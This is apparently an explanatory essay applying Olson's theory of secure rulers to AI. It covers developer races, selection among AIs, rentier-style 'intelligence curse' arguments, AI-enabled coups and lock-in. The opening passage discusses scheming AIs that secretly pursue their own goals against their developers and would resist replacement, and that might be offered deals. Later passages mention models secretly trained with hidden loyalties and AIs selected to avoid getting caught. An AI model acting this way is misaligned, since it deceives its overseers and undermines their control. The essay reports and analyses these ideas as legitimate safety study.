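If a model did have lasting goals and expected to be replaced, threats would not deter it much, because it would already expect to lose everything. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 essay by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, instead proposes making offers to AIs that secretly work against their developers but are not yet powerful enough to take control. A developer could promise such an AI a later reward for admitting its aims or doing honest work. The AI might accept because a rebellion would probably fail, and if it waited, a model with different goals might replace it.

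Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 2 per cent chance of getting it everything it wants. A promise of 5 per cent of what it wants is then worth more to it than rebelling, if it thinks the developer is more than 40 per cent likely to keep the promise. That level of trust could be hard to reach. No court would enforce the contract for the AI, and developers regularly test models in invented situations like Kyle's office, so a model has reason to suspect that the offer is another test.

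A developer in a race is also a risky debtor, because it may have lost its position by the time payment is due. In Olson's account, the subjects of an insecure king had the same problem. Setting the money aside with an independent trustee could help, if the AI believed the trustee existed.

### Incentive or habit?

The word "transitional" fits short-termism that responds to incentives. If a developer skips tests only because a rival might overtake it, it should start testing again when the rival is gone. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of two leading developers describing their own position in these terms at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to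 get. These statements are weak evidence of what either man would do, since neither expected to have to act on them soon.

Competition also affects which companies and AIs remain. A cautious company may go out of business or lose its staff to a bolder one, and customers may drop a careful AI for one that gets more done. The survivors can then act hastily out of habit, whatever their current incentives.

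Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will apply to AIs because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. New versions can resemble old ones without genes because developers reuse code and data and imitate successful products. In one of his examples, a company tells its AI not to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it tends to do better and others copy it.

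Suppose that 1 per cent of AIs are hasty and the rest are patient, and that the hasty ones spread 10 per cent faster in each generation. After about 48 generations, half of all AIs are hasty. If competition then stops and both kinds spread equally fast, the hasty share stays at half unless someone selects against it.

A singleton could act against short-termism among AIs. Bostrom suggests that it could tax the kinds of agent it wanted fewer of, subsidise others and ban the most dangerous. Kutasov and colleagues' results also give some reason to think that a developer can train out an unwanted trait it has noticed in a model. But the singleton would have to want to make these changes. If selection has also shaped whoever controls it, they may see nothing wrong with the habits that helped them win, and nobody outside would be strong enough to correct them.

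Applying this to short-termism goes beyond what Hendrycks argues. He writes about selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends to. A selfish AI can be very patient. Hendrycks expects successful AIs to protect themselves and accumulate power, and an AI that does both may well be looking far ahead. Competition could therefore produce AIs that treat people badly and plan centuries ahead.

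### Could competition make agents more patient?

Hanson thinks short-termism will end in the long run, without any side having to win first. In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes history as a fierce competition to control the distant future, in which almost everyone has acted for the short term because planning far ahead is so hard. Foragers planned little further than a hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can make modest plans for a few years. He argues that any group that learned to plan reliably over longer periods would gain an advantage, and that such groups would dominate if competition continued for long enough.

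This seems to contradict his account of the colonists, whom competition selects for neglecting the future. But the two are consistent if the colonists neglect the future of the places they leave behind and not that of their own descendants. A colonist that ruins one star system to reach the next may be doing the best it can for its distant descendants. Similarly, roving bandits don't need to care about any particular village as long as there are more villages ahead. Competition selects for agents that look after whatever their descendants will depend on, which may not include the people they now rule.

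In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so a group that took a long view could buy future influence cheaply by saving, yet few do. He suggests that genes partly explain why people have not already become more patient. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, which would make a benefit one generation away worth about half as much as the same benefit now. With 30-year generations, this implies a discount rate of roughly 2.3 per cent a year. A reader replied that ageing explains most of this impatience, because people have little reason to save for a self who will be old. An AI that did not age and copied itself exactly would lack both reasons for discounting.

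The winner might still be impatient. Hanson writes that "even immortals can prioritize the short run", and incentives within an organisation can shorten its plans whatever its lifespan. He points out that a failed five-year plan could wreck a manager's career, while someone can make a comfortable living from a fifty-year plan that fails after they retire. An AI whose developer rewards it for this week's results could also learn to prioritize the short run, even if no rival threatens it.

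If Hanson is right, an early victory could preserve short-termism. Continued competition would in time eliminate groups that planned badly, but a singleton that planned badly would have no competitor to overtake it. Bostrom recognises this danger. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, people can emigrate, neighbours can intervene, and more successful countries provide a model for reform. People under a bad singleton would have none of these protections, and it might be able to stay in power permanently.

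Hanson's argument is hard to rely on, though, because he gives no date. Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive* makes the reasonable point that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive for a year but not for decades, so anyone who cares about the long run has to take competition seriously. The same gradual process would have to eliminate impatient AI developers, but a developer could cause a catastrophe well before it went out of business.

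### The end of the race

Even if victory ended short-termism, the last part of the race could be the most dangerous. Hanson's colonists accept a high rate of failure even while they are in front. Those who fall behind become "risk-loving" and would give up a moderate speed for a chance of going much faster, even though they might well go much slower.

A developer that is twelve months behind might have a safe plan that would certainly make up six months and a reckless one with a one-in-five chance of making up fifteen. The reckless plan gains only three months on average, but if second place is worth nothing, the safe plan is useless and the reckless one offers a 20 per cent chance of getting ahead. In an ordinary market, second place is worth a good deal, and a company that loses this year can try again. Those advantages shrink as a rival gets closer to permanent victory, so the incentive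 to gamble should be strongest near the end.

States might do something more dangerous than gamble on technology. A government that expected a rival to become unbeatable next year would have a reason to sabotage or even attack it now. Knowing this, the rival might rush or strike first. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opponents still have significant power, and that trying to prevent one could be too. He calls conflict a "detour" on the way to a stable order, which he would rather reach by agreement.

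The losers might also remain dangerous. In eastern Congo, the FDLR attacked the villages of Basile far more often after the army drove it out. A defeated AI developer or state that kept its models could behave similarly if it no longer had a stake in the order the winner set up. Consolidation would require controlling the losers or reconciling with them, as well as overtaking them.

Even if short-termism ended once one side won, the race could do permanent harm first. Nobody knows the real risks, but suppose, for illustration, that the race carries a 5 per cent risk each year of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then 60 per cent. If the risk rises to 15 per cent in each of the last two years, that chance falls to 48 per cent. However patient the winner was, it could not bring back the dead or recover a dangerous model that a desperate rival had released.

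### How close is anyone to winning?

No developer had consolidated its position by late 2026. That May, Choi and colleagues still saw fierce competition among established companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta and newer ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks in January also suggest that no developer had a secure lead, since one beyond its rivals' reach could slow down without waiting for them to.

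The lead between countries is short by the standards of Olson's rulers. The strongest public models are American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. If training a new model takes three to six months, that lead amounts to only a generation or two of models. It is a poor guide to which country could defeat the other, because that also depends on chips, electricity, armies and how quickly each country puts its models to use.

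A small lead could grow if AI does more of the work of building its successors. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. But followers can copy a leader's methods, and good researchers change employers. For reasons like these, Hendrycks expects many different AIs to develop side by side. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually.

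Published test scores might not show the start of a decisive lead, because the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. A laboratory whose internal model was speeding up its research would have good commercial reasons to keep that quiet, and its rivals might still think the race was close.

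## Would a secure ruler with AI still need prosperous subjects?

Olson's secure ruler looks after his subjects because he taxes what they produce. His restraint therefore depends on both his security and an income that comes from their work. Olson could take the second condition for granted, but it might not hold for a company, state or AI that had beaten every rival if machines did most of the work.

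Suppose a ruler takes half of his subjects' income in tax and can school a village's children for 10 coins. If the schooling raises the villagers' income by 30 coins, he collects 15 more in tax, so he provides it. If machines do most of the work and the same schooling raises their income by only 3 coins, he collects 1.5 more and doesn't provide it, even though he is as secure and patient as before.

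McGuire and Olson's model shows how large the effect could be. In the running example, potential income is 40 × √G, where G is the ruler's spending on public goods. A secure autocrat spends 25 coins and leaves his subjects with 50. Suppose machines reduce the value of people's work by nine tenths, so their potential income falls to 4 × √G, and let G include only public goods that serve people, such as schools and clinics. At a tax of one half, the ruler collects √G from his subjects and spends G, so he keeps the most by spending a quarter of a coin. A tenfold fall in the value of people's work cuts his spending on them a hundredfold and leaves them with half a coin instead of 50.

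Their property would also be less safe. The ruler now nets only a quarter of a coin a year from them, which at a discount rate of 3 per cent is worth about 8 coins today. He gains by seizing what they own if it would fetch more than that.

The ruler may be far richer with AI. If the machines earn 1,000 coins a year and he takes half, he will gladly build power stations for them and keep thieves away. He still has an encompassing interest in the country's total income, but his subjects contribute so little to it that this interest no longer protects them.

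### Why AI might remove the condition

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten whoever holds power. A *rentier state*, one that lives mainly on income from a natural resource, needs its people's taxes less. Drago and Laine expect the same of a state that lives on taxes from AI companies. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

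Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, so a far-sighted king has some reason to prepare his people for other work. He also needs people to pump the oil and run his ministries. AI would not run out, and with good enough robots it could do those jobs too. They consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers for their children, and reply that this does not give anyone a reason to fund the schools.

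In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that much of what states do for their citizens stems from needing them to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. States everywhere have had this need, and workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Governments paid for schools and extended the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI gradually took over these roles, governments would have less reason to do such things, even if every AI did as it was told and nobody was plotting to seize power. This also applies to democracies, where people might go on voting while AI systems drafted laws that few voters or politicians could understand.

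Both arguments depend on AI replacing people's work instead of making it more valuable. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do the new tasks too. If they are wrong, and AI doubles what schooling adds to people's income, the ruler in the example gets back 30 coins for his 10 and has reason to build more schools. But the argument can hold even if people's work keeps some value, because he stops paying for the school once it adds less than 20 coins to their income.

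Rivalry between states could push in the same direction. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that states have to adopt whatever social order makes them competitive. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell. In an AI race, a state that taxed its AI companies to support people without work might fall behind one that didn't. A ruler who had defeated all his rivals could afford that support, but he would no longer have a military reason to keep his people healthy and loyal.

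### What rulers have done with oil money

Oil is a partial test because it brings a government money without much work from most of the population. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues studied foreign deposits in 17 banking havens, including Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 1977 to 2010. They looked at how these deposits changed with the world oil price, because rulers decide how much oil to pump but usually have little control over its price.

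When the oil price doubled, haven deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22 per cent, an increase worth almost 1.5 per cent of the average country's GDP. The doubling also raised GDP in oil-rich countries by about 10 per cent, so around 15 per cent of the windfall went into havens. Haven deposits from oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such effect.

The banks' figures give depositors' countries but not their names, so the money could in principle belong to ordinary businesses. Andersen and colleagues have two good reasons to suspect that it belongs to the political elite. Deposits from autocracies began to rise a few quarters before elections, especially from those that produced a lot of oil. They also found no similar rise when prices went up for commodities that governments usually don't control. The true amount may be higher, because the main estimate leaves out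 accounts held through shell companies in other havens.

The timing makes this weaker evidence about a secure ruler. An official who moves money abroad before an election probably fears losing office, so some of the theft may come from a short horizon. A ruler who could never lose power would not need a Swiss account, though he might spend just as much on himself at home.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) makes a more useful comparison, between two countries whose rulers both lasted for decades. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still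 above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

So oil income and a long reign do not determine how a ruler treats his people. (*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.) Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers used public services to win people over because they faced a serious threat of subversion in the 1960s and 1970s, when rebels controlled much of the southern province of Dhofar. They found support for this by comparing oil states that had faced such threats with others around the world. They expect an oil-rich ruler who faces no such threat to share the money with a small circle and neglect everyone else.

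This is a serious problem for the hope that security will make a ruler generous. In Olson's theory, fear of losing power makes a ruler plunder, but in Oman it seems to have made the sultan build clinics. Both can be true, because Olson's ruler chooses between taking his subjects' wealth now and taxing it later, while the sultan was deciding how much of his oil money to spend on keeping his subjects quiet. A ruler whose income came from AI would face the same decision as the sultan, but once his power was secure, he would no longer face the threat that had made the sultan generous.

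Armed groups in eastern Congo also governed less when coltan gave them a better income than the villages did. About 73.5 per cent of people in Congo as a whole lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's enormous mineral wealth, but this is weaker evidence because decades of war would have impoverished them anyway.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and working courts, before anyone found oil there. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

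But Norway's government has always depended on its people's work. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue, so a government that let schools decay would soon collect less tax. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a large windfall, but their control has not been tested there under a government that hardly needed them.

Botswana began with much less, as one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Prospectors found its first large diamond deposit the following year, and its economy then grew faster than almost any other for three decades under elected governments. In *An African Success Story* (2003), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson partly credit older Tswana customs, under which chiefs had to hear criticism in public assemblies. They also point out that the country's politicians owned many cattle and so wanted secure property rights for themselves.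 This supports Olson's theory, because the leaders drew income from the same economy as their voters and depended on it before the diamond money arrived. Rulers who owned only AI companies would not depend on their subjects' economy in this way.

### Could people keep a claim on the wealth?

One proposal is to give everyone a share in the AI economy. If citizens owned a large part of it and also controlled the government, they would be like McGuire and Olson's super-encompassing majority, which has no reason to exploit anyone. The size of the share matters. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small part can cause it. It also finds that direct payments to people do the most to prevent conflict.

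Shares are only useful to people if they can keep them. An ordinary ruler hesitates to seize a mill because other owners would stop building mills. If AI companies pay for new machines out of their own profits, seizing the public's shares would not deter any investment the ruler needs. Suppose that people own half of the machines and receive 500 coins a year from them. A secure ruler who cancelled the shares would gain 500 coins a year without reducing future production, so something other than his financial interest would have to stop him.

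Kulveit and colleagues make a similar objection to payments from the state. A government that depends on taxpayers has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. If people instead depend on the government for their income, it can threaten to cut them off. The payments would solve an economic problem, but they would require citizens to trust the state more when it has less reason to be trustworthy. For this reason, *Position* argues for passing a tax on AI early, while governments still have an incentive to care about their citizens.

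Institutions built beforehand may outlast the incentives that produced them. Courts and elections have restrained leaders with short horizons, and Norway's kept working after the country found oil. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse. They trust the threat of revolt less, though it seems to have worked in Oman, because a ruler can return to repression once the danger passes, and AI could help him find plotters and fight them with drones.

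They also want developers to build technologies that keep people useful, so that a government still earns something from its citizens' success. This would preserve Olson's condition rather than replace it. Its feasibility depends on whether people working with AI continue to produce more than AI alone, which nobody can guarantee.

A ruler might also care about people for their own sake, and AI would let him help them with a smaller share of his revenue. In the running example, the autocrat's subjects kept 50 coins. If the ruler now receives 500 coins a year from machines, giving them the same amount would take a tenth of his revenue. If he receives 5,000, it would take a hundredth. Olson's autocrat spent on his subjects only if he got back at least as much as he gave up, but a very rich ruler who is only slightly fond of his subjects could make them richer than they had ever been.

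This is a good reason not to treat ruin as inevitable, but people would have no protection if the ruler or his successor changed his mind. The price of leaving them alone could also rise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines might compete with people for land and energy. A field that feeds a village might earn the ruler far more if it were covered in solar panels, and he would give up that extra income every year he left the village alone.

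### An army that cannot refuse

Even a ruler funded by oil needs other people to keep him in power. His soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, his officials can quietly ignore an order, and either may join a coup. A sensible ruler therefore keeps at least these people content and avoids doing too much harm to their families.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could let a small group seize power without such help. A head of state might openly order military AI systems to obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and those models might build the same loyalty into the next generation. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup. The same systems could protect the new ruler afterwards.

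On Myerson's island, the ruler paid 75 of his 90 coins a year to captains who could depose him. If machines that cost 10 coins a year to run could fight as well as the captains, replacing the captains would let him keep 80 coins instead of 15. He would no longer have to answer to anyone or share anything with the captains. By Olson's reasoning, his time horizon would also lengthen, because the people most likely to overthrow him would be gone.

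The ruler would still depend on whoever could change the machines' instructions. He might have replaced thousands of possible mutineers with a few engineers, any one of whom could be as dangerous as a general. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single person controls the most capable systems. An AI soldier that reliably refused illegal orders might restrain a ruler better than a frightened conscript does. Those who want this protection have to build it in before someone takes power, because a secure ruler would have little reason to add it later.

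### What would a patient ruler be patient for?

When people's work is valuable, a long horizon helps them, because schools and roads pay off over many years. When machines produce nearly everything, it may do the reverse. Suppose that a ruler has 10 coins that he could either give to his subjects or put into machines that earn 5 per cent a year. In fifty years the investment would grow to about 115 coins. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that is worth 26 coins to him today. At 10 per cent it is worth about 1. A patient ruler thus gives up much more by being generous. (An impatient one might spend the 10 coins on a palace, so his subjects would not necessarily do any better under him.)

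A ruler who saved on this scale would look very far-sighted. He would waste nothing, avoid debt and keep building, but his subjects might get none of the benefit. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly by ordinary measures while almost all its activity goes to building computers and running calculations unrelated to human needs.

He might also be patient in order to expand. In lecture notes on dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan asks, "Why grow when you can conquer?" A ruler who had defeated everyone could still want the oceans, Mars or other star systems. Olson thought autocrats' appetite for territory had no limit. Stalin's long-term planning produced steel mills and a famine, even though his subjects had value to him as workers.

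Lasting control may be the most worrying of these aims. Caplan notes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, and that only a small part of this brutality was necessary to stay in power. He thinks its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, these rulers sacrificed a great deal for a long-term project, and more patience would have made them pursue it more persistently.

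### Rule that nobody outlives

Totalitarian governments have so far been fairly short-lived. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of the chapter, Caplan notes that war destroyed Hitler's, while the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks this may have been luck. A regime needs successors who believe in it, but as long as freer and richer countries exist, future leaders will learn about them and may lose their faith. A regime that hid the outside world from them would fall behind its rivals. The main dangers he sees are therefore technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards a world government, which would leave no better country to compare with.

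Olson welcomed heirs because they give a king a reason to plan beyond his own lifetime, while Caplan argues that the leader's death has been the best chance for subjects of the worst regimes. Olson's argument works for a ruler who wants revenue and can get it only from prosperous people. If the ruler doesn't want revenue, or can get it another way, an heir who continues his policies may prolong the damage.

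Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 per cent, a figure he called a guess. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, arguing that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. The two are partly talking about different things, because a regime could last a thousand years without lasting forever. To have an even chance of surviving a thousand years, a regime's chance of ending in any given year would have to be about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400, which very few governments have come close to.

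AI could make such a low hazard more plausible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do the full range of human work could preserve a set of goals unchanged for millions of years or more. Human goals change as people forget, reinterpret and die, but digital minds could keep many copies of themselves, compare them to find errors, and restore an original if a later version drifted. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the framers of the American constitution what they meant.

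They claim this would be technically possible, but the claim rests on demanding assumptions. Developers would have to know how to give an AI goals that it reliably kept, and the institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. Preserving goals perfectly also would not make them wise, and a regime that misunderstood its surroundings could still destroy itself.

The same technology could protect people by enforcing a constitution against everyone, including the ruler who set it up. No court could hold Olson's autocrat or his successor to a promise to respect property, but such an AI could. The ruler would need a reason to set it up, though. Olson's autocrat would have welcomed a way to bind himself, since his subjects would then have invested more and he could have taxed the results. A ruler who relies on machines instead of his subjects for investment gains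 nothing from their trust, so he would need another reason to protect them, and he would have to act before he or a successor stopped wanting to.
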